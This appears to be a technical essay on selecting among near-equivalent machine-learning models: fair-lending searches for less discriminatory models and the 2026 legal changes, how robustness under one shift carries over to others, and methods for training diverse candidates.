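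A lender can search honestly and still choose the more discriminatory model. Suppose it finds two models with the same gap and deploys one, but the other turns out to have a smaller gap among later applicants. Data from those applicants could help the lender choose a better model for the future, but it could not have known which model would do better when it made its choice. Some scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. Laufer and colleagues object that this could punish firms that searched honestly. In their Adult experiment with different seeds, the search passed over the model with the smallest test-set gap 70% of the time.

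### Is a gap unavoidable?

When groups repay at different rates, a gap in approval rates is unavoidable only for a sufficiently accurate model, though lenders sometimes argue that it is unavoidable for any model. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay. A perfect model would have a 20-point gap, and closing it would take at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200. A model without a gap can therefore be up to 90% accurate, so a lender whose model is only 80% accurate can't defend its gap as unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but constructing the model in their proof requires knowing who will repay, so the result doesn't show that training could produce one.

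Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A lender with full knowledge of the population could still efficiently find a model as close to the best one as it liked. They therefore argue that computational difficulty is a weak excuse if the law requires only models with a significantly smaller gap.

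### How long to search, and at whose expense

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives lenders a rule for when to stop training new models, in response to industry critics who object that a lender could always train one more. For example, if another model costs $1,000 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, the lender should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.1 points.

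The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

$$\bar p_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds throughout the search, so the lender can check the results after each model and decide whether to continue. A better model can at most eliminate the remaining gap, so the expected reduction is at most that gap multiplied by p̄.

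Suppose the best gap so far is 10 points and δ is 5%. After 60 models, p̄ is about 11%, so the next model could reduce the gap by up to 1.1 points on average. The lender would need nearly 1,000 models to bring this limit below 0.1 points, or about 450 if it can assume that models with very small gaps are no more common than those with slightly larger ones.

These limits are very cautious. In experiments on credit, employment and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. Their certificate covers only further runs of the same training procedure, so a lender that stops after 60 models might still reduce the gap much more by changing the inputs.

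People also disagree about who should search for an alternative. Under HUD's test, the person suing must prove that one exists, but usually doesn't have the lender's model or data. This is the main practical argument for requiring lenders to search. HUD has also changed its position on how much expense a lender should accept. In 2020, it said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some additional cost would not rule one out.

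Lost accuracy is another drawback. With 100,000 applicants, a tolerance of two percentage points allows 2,000 more wrong decisions. *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, a summary of work by Gillis and colleagues, leaves open whether an alternative may be less accurate at all. The extra mistakes may harm the people the search is meant to help. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) warns that narrowing the gap in approvals can leave the most vulnerable borrowers with less accurate decisions. In the example above, a lender could close the gap by approving 60 women at random, but about 24 of them would default. Caro and colleagues recommend that regulators balance equal approval rates against equal accuracy.

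Lenders have tested models for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study by the non-profit Upturn and academic researchers based on 35 interviews, found that lenders have basic safeguards that are largely absent in other fields. Lenders vary widely, however, in how they test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory alternatives.

### The law in late 2026

Much of this argument relies on a federal rule that no longer exists. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules. By January 2026, three financial regulators had removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's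 *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026).

One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Under the new text, ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB reasons that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex does not cover unintended effects, as National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains. It also argues that disparate-impact liability may push lenders to consider race in ways that raise constitutional problems.

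Lenders still cannot legally use neutral-looking criteria as deliberate stand-ins for protected characteristics. A lender that chose the model with the larger gap in order to exclude a group could still be liable, but under the new rule, one that never looked for an alternative probably would not be. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

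Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact rule and leave the details to the courts, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's ruling. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. For hiring models, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation.

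State laws also remain in force. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey had already issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, and Laufer and colleagues cite it among official statements that firms should search for less discriminatory models.

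The courts may still reject the CFPB's interpretation, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the new rule in federal court on October 29, 2026. For now, federal law gives credit-card companies much less reason than a year earlier to search for a less discriminatory model. But mortgage lenders, and any lender in a state that enforces its own disparate-impact rules, can still face claims that they overlooked one.

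## Whether robustness to one shift carries over to others

A lender that picks a model for its small gap between men and women hopes the gap will stay small when the economy worsens or the mix of applicants changes. But it can't confirm this from a search that measured the gap only on applicants like those in the training data.

The fourth premise is that a candidate's advantage under the tested shifts carries over to untested ones. The main experiment on image classifiers found no clear sign of this for models that differ only in their seed, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

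### How much of a gain carries over

Suppose a developer chooses the candidate with the best score under shift A, and the deployed model then meets shift B. Let ρ be the correlation, across candidates, between true accuracy under A and true accuracy under B. If the true accuracies follow bell curves, a candidate that is one standard deviation above average under A will be ρ standard deviations above average under B, on average. The winner's expected true lead under B is therefore

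$$L_B = \rho\,\frac{\tau_B}{\tau_A}\,L_A = \rho\,c(N)\,\tau_B\,\sqrt{r}$$

Here L_A is the winner's expected true lead under A, τ_A and τ_B are the true spreads, c(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and r is the reliable share of the test for shift A. When that test has little noise, the developer gets ρ times the gain that a noiseless test of B would have given. A wider spread under A increases the gain under B only by making the test more reliable.

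Across the 50 ResNet-50 models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images and 0.8 points on images with altered contrast. Nearly all of the spread on pixelated images reflects real differences between the models, so picking the best of the 50 on that test should gain about 2.25 × 2.4 = 5.4 points on it. If ρ were 0.2, a value used here only for illustration, the same model would gain 0.2 × 2.25 × 0.8 = 0.36 points on altered contrast. The table repeats the calculation for the other tests.

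| Test | Spread (points) | Gain from choosing on this test | Gain from choosing on pixelated images, ρ = 0.2 | Same, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are probably a little too high, because some of those small spreads is noise.

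If ρ is 0.2, the best model on pixelated images would beat the average candidate on images with altered contrast about two times in three, compared with half the time for an arbitrary pick. If ρ is 0.5, it would do so about nine times in ten. The correlation could also be negative. A model that relies more on outlines than on fine texture might do well on pixelated images but badly on low-contrast ones, where outlines are harder to find. Choosing a model by its results on pixelated images would then make the deployed model worse on low-contrast images.

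### Correlations between seeds

D'Amour and colleagues calculated how strongly scores on different ImageNet-C tests correlated with each other and with ordinary accuracy, separately across the 50 ResNet-50 models and across the 30 fine-tunings of BiT, the larger pretrained classifier. The 95% confidence interval for every correlation contained zero.

These results are good evidence against a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 among the ResNet-50 models, but they can't distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. With 50 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, and with 30 models it runs from about −0.17 to 0.52. If the true correlation were 0.2, an experiment with 50 models would detect it only about 28% of the time, and a developer would need around 190 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

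Measurement noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. It multiplies the true correlation by √(r_A r_B), where r_A and r_B are the shares of the variance in each test's scores that come from true differences between models. This factor is at least 0.95 for the pixelation and contrast tests, so noise hardly matters there, but it can greatly weaken the correlation between small tests. Suppose a developer compares candidates on two tests of 287 images each, with a true spread of 1 point and noise of 1.3 points. A true correlation of 0.5 would then show up as about 0.19, and the developer might wrongly conclude that robustness doesn't carry over.

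One correlation stood out, but it was between ordinary accuracy and a stress test. BiT models that did better on the ordinary ImageNet test also tended to do better on ObjectNet (correlation 0.47, interval 0.13 to 0.71). By the formula, choosing the best of the 30 by ordinary accuracy would gain about half a point on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues also varied how they drew these models' starting weights for fine-tuning, which may explain part of the correlation. For the ResNet-50 models, the correlation was only 0.22 (interval −0.06 to 0.47).

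A genetics experiment in the same paper used 1,000 linear models, enough for a precise answer. The models predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit many of these variants together, so each model could use a different but nearly interchangeable selection of them. The models predicted about equally well for British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, but varied much more for non-British participants. The correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was 0.135 (interval 0.07 to 0.20). A developer who chose the best of 50 such models on British data would gain only about 0.3 standard deviations on the non-British data. The experiment measures how well ordinary validation carries over to a shift, so a stress test on a third population might be a better or worse guide.

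D'Amour and colleagues also prove that equally accurate models can have unrelated weaknesses. They analyse a simplified neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that only the second layer learns. When the network and the dataset are both very large, two networks with different random first layers have almost exactly the same ordinary error. But for either network, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples its error and barely changes the other's. A test using that shift would rank the targeted network last, but it wouldn't show how the others perform under shifts aimed at them. Real shifts are rarely aimed at one model, so the proof doesn't show how often a new camera would affect equally accurate models this differently.

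### Better pipelines do better almost everywhere

People who expect robustness to carry over are often thinking of comparisons between different kinds of model, such as BiT and ResNet-50. BiT models average 86% accuracy on the ordinary test, against 76% for ResNet-50 models. They also lead by 56% to 20% on pixelated images, 46% to 9% on altered contrast and 52% to 26% on ObjectNet. Across all 80 models, scores on pixelated and altered-contrast images would have a correlation of about 0.99 even if ρ were zero within each group. The gap between the groups is a good reason to use BiT instead of ResNet-50, but it doesn't help a developer choose among 30 BiT models.

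In 2020, Taori and colleagues found a way to separate the two comparisons in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models with higher ordinary accuracy generally did better on shifted images as well, so the researchers fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy under a shift from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

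$$E(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds what is typical for models with the same ordinary accuracy. If models with 76% ordinary accuracy typically get 64% on a new set of photographs and one of them gets 67%, its effective robustness is 3 points. Near-equivalent candidates have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so when one does better than another under a shift, nearly all of the gap is a difference in effective robustness.

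Taori and colleagues found that models with effective robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, often had little or none under natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which improved robustness to natural shifts in several cases. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to use ImageNet-C, a test of artificial damage, to choose a model for a new camera. However, the models in the study differed in much more than their seeds, so the finding may not apply to near-equivalent models.

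Wenzel and colleagues studied more varied tasks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks with nine architectures, using one dataset from each of 172 pairs for training and the other for testing under a shift. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data tended to rise together, but the relationship depended heavily on the datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on ImageNet also holds for retinal photographs.

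### When training for one shift helps with another

In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images with one kind of distortion. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) did no better than chance (about 6% with 16 categories) on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, so a developer can't judge by appearance whether one test can replace another.

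Hendrycks and colleagues reported better results in *The Many Faces of Robustness* in 2021. They trained a ResNet-50 on images altered in two ways. One method passed each image through another network with randomly distorted weights, and the other mixed together several simple changes. Using both methods reduced the error rate on ImageNet-C and also on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, where it fell from about 64% to 53%. The methods did little to help models classify shop fronts photographed in a different country. Robustness to artificial damage seems to have carried over to changes in texture and style, but not to changes in what the objects look like.

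In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, also from 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested whether similarity between the alterations used in training and the damage in the tests explains such results. They measured similarity using a neural network's internal features and found that error tended to be lower when similarity was higher. They then built a test from ten kinds of damage chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C gained much less on the new test.

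All three experiments changed how the models were trained. Training on noisy images can teach a network to undo one specific kind of noise, whereas a developer who chooses among finished models only uses differences that already exist. Robustness gained through selection could therefore carry over to other shifts better than robustness gained through training, but there is little direct evidence either way.

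### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Researchers in domain generalization have to choose models for shifts they cannot test. They train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and want it to work on a new one. In PACS, a common dataset in the field, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the model, because every rule assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They compared three such rules using DomainBed, a software package they built.

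Training-domain validation pools held-out data from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This is ordinary validation, and it assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation comes closer to choosing a model under one shift in the hope that it will do well under another. To prepare for sketches, the developer trains a model without cartoons and tests it on them, then repeats this for paintings and for photographs. The developer then trains a final model on all three domains, using the settings with the highest average accuracy. This method assumes that cartoons, paintings, photographs and sketches are like random draws from one population of domains.

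The oracle rule picks the model that does best on held-out sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen. But it shows roughly what a perfectly matched stress test could achieve. They allowed only 20 evaluations on the new domain per method.

Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't help choose among seeds, because it selects settings and then trains a new model on all the domains. In Jordan's experiments, even a tiny change to one weight had almost the same effect as a new seed. Adding a whole domain to the training data is a far larger change, so a seed that did well when the cartoons were held out would probably have no advantage once they were included.

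Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks using nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times to see how much the results depended on luck in the search. Plain training, which minimises the average error over all the domains, did as well as the methods designed for domain generalization.

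On PACS, plain training averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Most earlier work had used a smaller network, which probably explains part of the lead. Plain training was 5.1 points ahead on paintings but 1.4 points behind on cartoons.

The paper's 2021 revision found that ordinary validation led to better models than leave-one-domain-out did. The oracle rule added about two points to the average accuracy of plain training. A matched test therefore helped, but testing on other domains was worse than using no stress test. Part of the reason may be that leave-one-domain-out evaluates settings using models trained on fewer domains than the final one.

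Later researchers have often used ordinary validation too. *PGrad* (2023), which proposes a training method, validates on a pool of 20% of the data from each training domain and calls this "the popular setup". It tries only two random combinations of settings in each search, so the choice of model can't have contributed much to its results.

### Using one shift to choose for another

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested more directly whether results under one shift can guide a choice for another. They trained thousands of small classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different settings and seeds, then used ordinary data to calculate 36 measures for each classifier. One is sharpness, or how much a model's error rises after small changes to its weights. Each measure gives a selection rule, such as "choose the model with the lowest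 sharpness".

The two shifts were CIFAR-10-C, which contains damaged images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of images with small changes. The researchers grouped the models into ten sets. In nine of the sets, they found which measure worked best for choosing a model under one shift. They used that measure to choose a model from the tenth set and evaluated the model under the other shift. They repeated this with each set left out in turn.

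They scored each choice by its normalized regret:

$$\bar R = \frac{y_{\text{chosen}} - y_{\text{best}}}{y_{\text{worst}} - y_{\text{best}}}$$

Here y is a model's training accuracy minus its accuracy under the shift, so a lower y is better. Regret is 0 for the best model in the set and 1 for the worst.

| How the measure was chosen | Regret under CIFAR-10-P | Regret under CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
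| By results under the other shift | 0.196 | 0.274 |
| By results on ordinary data | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| By results under the same shift | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| No measure, random model | 0.377 | 0.421 |

Choosing models by their results under the other shift reduced regret by between a third and a half compared with choosing at random. Choosing by results on ordinary data reduced it slightly more, but with only ten sets the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that either is a better guide than the other. Even results under the same shift were no better a guide, which suggests that ten sets may be too few to tell good measures from mediocre ones.

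The results also depended on the network architecture. When models were chosen for CIFAR-10-C by their results on CIFAR-10-P, regret was 0.10 for one architecture and 0.49 for another. A regret of 0.49 is worse than the average from choosing at random.

Three features of the experiment limit what a developer can conclude from it. Both shifts used forms of Gaussian noise, so they were more alike than pixelation and a new camera would be. Nakai and colleagues also used the first shift to choose a measure, whereas a developer using stress tests would choose a model by its own score under that shift. Finally, a small gap between training and shifted accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A model that falls from 85% to 70% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 75%, but most users would prefer the one that gets 75%.

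### Avoiding the worst candidate

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked large language models to guess how strongly each variable in a table of data should affect the outcome. They then fitted simple linear models whose estimates could be pulled towards these guesses. Combining twelve versions of the language models with four ways of using the guesses gave 48 candidates for each of five datasets.

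Each dataset had a real shift. For house prices in Boston, the researchers trained on areas with newer housing and tested on areas with older housing. For cancer deaths, they trained on counties in the American South and tested on counties elsewhere. They chose among the 48 candidates by cross-validation on the training population alone.

On the Boston data, the candidates' squared error in the new population ranged from 2.3% worse than a standard model's to 11.2% better, and the chosen candidate's was 2.7% better. On the cancer data, the range was from 2.9% worse to 6.1% better, and the chosen candidate's was 2.1% better. Cross-validation could barely separate the leading candidates. On three of the five datasets, the winner led the next distinct candidate by only 0.06 standard errors.

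Langseth and colleagues conclude that selection protected them from the worst candidates but did not find the best. The evidence for protection is weak, because picking one of the 48 candidates at random for each dataset would avoid the worst one on all five about 90% of the time. On the Boston data, the chosen candidate's gain was below the midpoint between the worst and best gains.

In the cancer data, the language model's guesses reduced one model's error by 3.9% outside the South but by only about 0.1% on held-out Southern counties. Ordinary cross-validation on Southern counties struggled because it could hardly detect an improvement that appeared almost entirely outside the South. A stress test on counties from another region might have detected it, but the researchers deliberately used no data from outside the training population, so their results don't show how well such a test would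 have worked.

### Several different tests or one larger test

Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of labelled test images and doesn't know which shift is coming. The images could all be pixelated, or the developer could divide them among K kinds of shift and rank the candidates by their average score. Assume that the candidates have the same true spread τ under every shift and that any two shifts have the same correlation ρ. Let σ be the noise of one test that uses all the images. Dividing the images gives each of the K tests a noise variance of Kσ², but averaging K scores reduces this to σ² again. The winner's expected lead under a shift that nobody tested is then

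$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{c(N)\,\rho\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)+\sigma^2}}$$

The number of kinds of shift, K, appears only in the term (1 − ρ)/K, which comes from strengths specific to the tested shifts. Testing more kinds of shift averages these strengths out, whereas testing more images only reduces σ. The table gives the winner's expected lead, in points, for 50 candidates with a true spread of 1 point and ρ = 0.2.

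| Total noise (points) | One kind of shift | Four kinds | Ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Quadrupling the number of images halves the noise. If the noise starts at 2 points, this raises the lead from 0.20 to 0.32, while dividing the existing images among four kinds of shift raises it only to 0.21. If the noise starts at 0.5 points, quadrupling the number of images of the same kind raises the lead from 0.40 to 0.44, while dividing the existing images among four kinds of shift raises it to 0.56. The two options are about equally good when the noise is as large as the true spread. A developer with a few hundred images should therefore collect more before adding other kinds of shift, and one with 50,000 pixelated images should put any further effort into other kinds of shift.

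The tests also have to differ in how they rank the candidates. Ten tests of the same weakness would add little to one, because scores on such tests tended to correlate in the language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. How similar two tests look can be misleading, as it was with the two kinds of noise, so the developer should check how strongly the candidates' scores on them correlate.

Averaging scores from several different stress tests loses much of the benefit of variety if one test's scores vary far more than the others'. Among the ResNet-50 models, scores varied much more on pixelated images than on images with altered contrast, motion blur or altered brightness. If the scores were uncorrelated, pixelation would account for about 83% of the variance in the average of the four, and the developer would be choosing mainly on pixelation. Dividing each score by its standard deviation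 across candidates gives the tests equal influence, but it also gives a small, noisy test as much influence as a large one.

A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can test on several kinds. If the developer knows which camera the clinic will use, they can test on images from that camera, for which ρ is close to 1. With noise of 1 point, choosing a model by its score on those images would gain about 1.6 points in the clinic, four times as much as choosing by scores on ten other kinds of shift with the same number of images.

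## Where candidates that differ in useful ways come from

Even with a perfect test on images from the clinic's camera, a developer can only choose the best of the models it has trained. If they all misread blurry images, the chosen model will too. This is a reason to look for ways to train more varied models.

Candidates differ in a useful way if they score the same in ordinary validation but vary in how well they do what the developer cares about, such as reading images from the new camera. Many differences are not useful. For example, Jordan's CIFAR-10 models often gave different answers but were about equally accurate.

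### A hundred models that all learn colour

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) coloured a set of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour, with every 1 pink and every 5 orange, for example. A model can classify these images perfectly by either colour or shape. The test images had random colours, so only a model that used shape could do well on them. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs would reach about 14%. When the researchers steered a model away from using colour, it reached 90%.

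In the two-weight model described earlier, the starting weights determined how much the model relied on each input. Here they hardly matter, because colour is much easier to learn than shape. Researchers call the tendency to learn the easiest feature that fits the data "simplicity bias". If one run in 1,000 learned shape, a set of 100 runs would include no such run about 90% of the time.

### New seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning

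Changing the random seed produces more useful differences between models when no single shortcut is so easy to learn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times per task, to separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. All 100 models fine-tuned for MNLI, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues had used, scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on its ordinary test data.

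They then compared the variance between the five groups with the variance within them, using a ratio called F. If the pretraining seed made no difference, F would be about 1. With 20 models per group, a standard formula converts F into the share of the total variance that comes from pretraining:

$$\text{share} = \frac{F-1}{F-1+20}$$

| Stress test | F | Share from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |
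| Negation | 19.6 | 48% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 36% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |

These shares are rough because they come from only five pretraining runs. They suggest that a developer who repeats only the fine-tuning gets about 90% of the full spread on HANS, but only about two-thirds on misspelled sentences. Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning, so repeating the pretraining would be hard to justify for HANS.

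The fine-tuned models often differed in meaningful ways. D'Amour and colleagues compared how 20 fine-tunings of a single BERT rated the similarity of two sentences, and looked for the main way the ratings differed. At its extremes, this difference matched gender stereotypes. Some models treated "man" and "nurse" as a contradiction and others did not.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They used each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little between models (62.6% ± 1.2 points). But the correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across models.

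Sellam and colleagues also continued pretraining each model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. Picking the least biased of the 25 original models would apparently give a correlation below 0.26, though part of that difference is probably luck because the test covers only 60 occupations. A developer can also do the extra training and then pick the least biased model, since the correlations still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4 after that training.

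More recent evidence is less encouraging. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, an openly available family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compares the runs' task performance, internal representations and course of training, and concludes that language modelling is "largely stable", with some exceptions. Models with similar average performance can still differ widely on a particular stress test, as the MultiBERTs show. There seems to be little public evidence on how much seeds change the behaviour of today's much larger chat models.

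### New settings and new data

A developer can also vary the settings or the training data. In experiments described earlier, each gave more variety than new seeds alone. Jordan used a higher learning rate, and Laufer and colleagues trained random forests on different samples of the data. Larger changes to the settings may also lower ordinary accuracy, which would leave fewer near-equivalent models.

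None of this helps much with the coloured digits. Every subset of the training images has the same match between colour and digit, so no subset would train a model to rely on shape rather than colour. If a few per cent of the images broke the pattern, the developer could train some candidates mostly on those.

### Making models use different features

Several methods train models together, or one after another, and penalize them for being too similar. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures similarity by comparing the models' input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a model's output would change with a slight change to each pixel. If two models' gradients are at right angles, the small change that affects one model most has almost no effect on the other, so the two models probably rely on different features.

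Write M for the number of models, ℓₐ(x) for model a's error on training image x, and gₐ for its input gradient there. The method minimises

$$\sum_x \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_a \ell_a(x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b}\cos^2(g_a,g_b) + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_a \lVert \mathrm{proj}(g_a)-g_a\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term makes every model fit the training labels, and the second pushes the models' gradients towards right angles to each other. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each penalty counts.

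The two-weight model shows why a third term is needed. Its input gradient is (w₁, w₂). The two seeds in that example led to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), for which cos² is 0.37. It is zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which rely on one input each, but also for (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔), which fit the training data equally well and still mix the two inputs. With thousands of pixels, there are far more such solutions, and in practice the models tend to rely on different isolated pixels.

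The third term discourages this. Teney and colleagues use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which natural images vary, project each gradient onto those directions, and penalise the remainder. They then drop both penalties and fine-tune each model on images that keep only the pixels that matter more to that model than to the others.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone is enough to predict the label. Each of the four test sets keeps only one picture informative and randomises the others. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model on each test set.

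| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50.0 | about 50 | 50.0 |
| Right angles only, 1,024 models | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| Both penalties and fine-tuning, 8 models | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on the test set's own kind of data | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

With ordinary training, models learned only the digit and performed at chance on the other three test sets. Eight models trained with both penalties and then fine-tuned did almost as well on every test set as models trained for that set.

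The gain on real data was smaller but substantial. The Camelyon17 dataset tests whether a model can recognise tumours in tissue slides from hospitals it has not seen. Teney and colleagues froze all of an existing network except its final classifier, which they retrained. With ordinary training, different seeds all gave about 68.4% on the test hospital. With both penalties, the best of 12 classifiers reached 81.6% on average, so the frozen network must have contained useful information that ordinary training did not use. But on the same test, NoisyStudent, a method that also learns from unlabelled images, reached 86.7% without choosing among classifiers that were forced to differ.

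### Why ordinary validation cannot make the choice

Teney and colleagues chose the best model with hindsight, using scores on the test data. They argue that a developer could not replace this with ordinary validation without further assumptions. For example, suppose the right answer for the coloured digits follows the colour in one clinic and the shape in another. The training and validation data are the same for both, so any rule that uses only those data will choose the same model for both clinics and be wrong in one of them. More validation data wouldn't help, because colour and shape would match there too.

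This argument is about what validation can guarantee, so it doesn't contradict Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that ordinary validation worked better than leaving out a domain. Teney and colleagues accept that ordinary validation may be a useful rule of thumb, because real data often have some structure that carries over to new settings, but they say that nobody yet knows when to rely on it. In their Camelyon17 experiments, accuracy on slides from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy on either of the two new sets of hospitals, and the best model for one set was typically not the best for the other.

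A small number of labels from the hospital where the model will be deployed may be enough to choose between candidates. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test. This is far higher than the correlations between different shifts in the previous section because these images come from the same hospital as the test.

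### Choosing between forced alternatives with a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reduce the number of labels further with a method called DivDis. It suits a clinic that has plenty of images from its new camera but little time for experts to label them. DivDis trains one network with several "heads", small classifiers that share the same underlying features. Each head learns to predict the labels of the training data. At the same time, a penalty on the unlabelled images from the new setting makes the heads' predictions as independent of each other as possible. For heads i and j, the penalty is the mutual information between their predictions:

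$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of images for which head i predicts a and head j predicts b. Suppose both heads answer "yes" half the time. If they always agree, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, because the second head could be using the same feature and reversing the answer. It is zero when the second head agrees with the first on exactly half of the "yes" images and half of the "no" images. An optional extra term stops a head from giving nearly every image the same label.

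The developer then asks an expert to label the images on which the heads disagree most, 16 of them in most of the experiments, and keeps the head that gets the most right. This uses expert time efficiently, because images on which the heads agree would not affect their ranking. If one of two heads is right on 80% of the disputed images, 16 labels will identify it as the better one more than 99% of the time. But its score on those images is a poor estimate of its accuracy in the clinic, so the developer still needs a reserve test of ordinary images.

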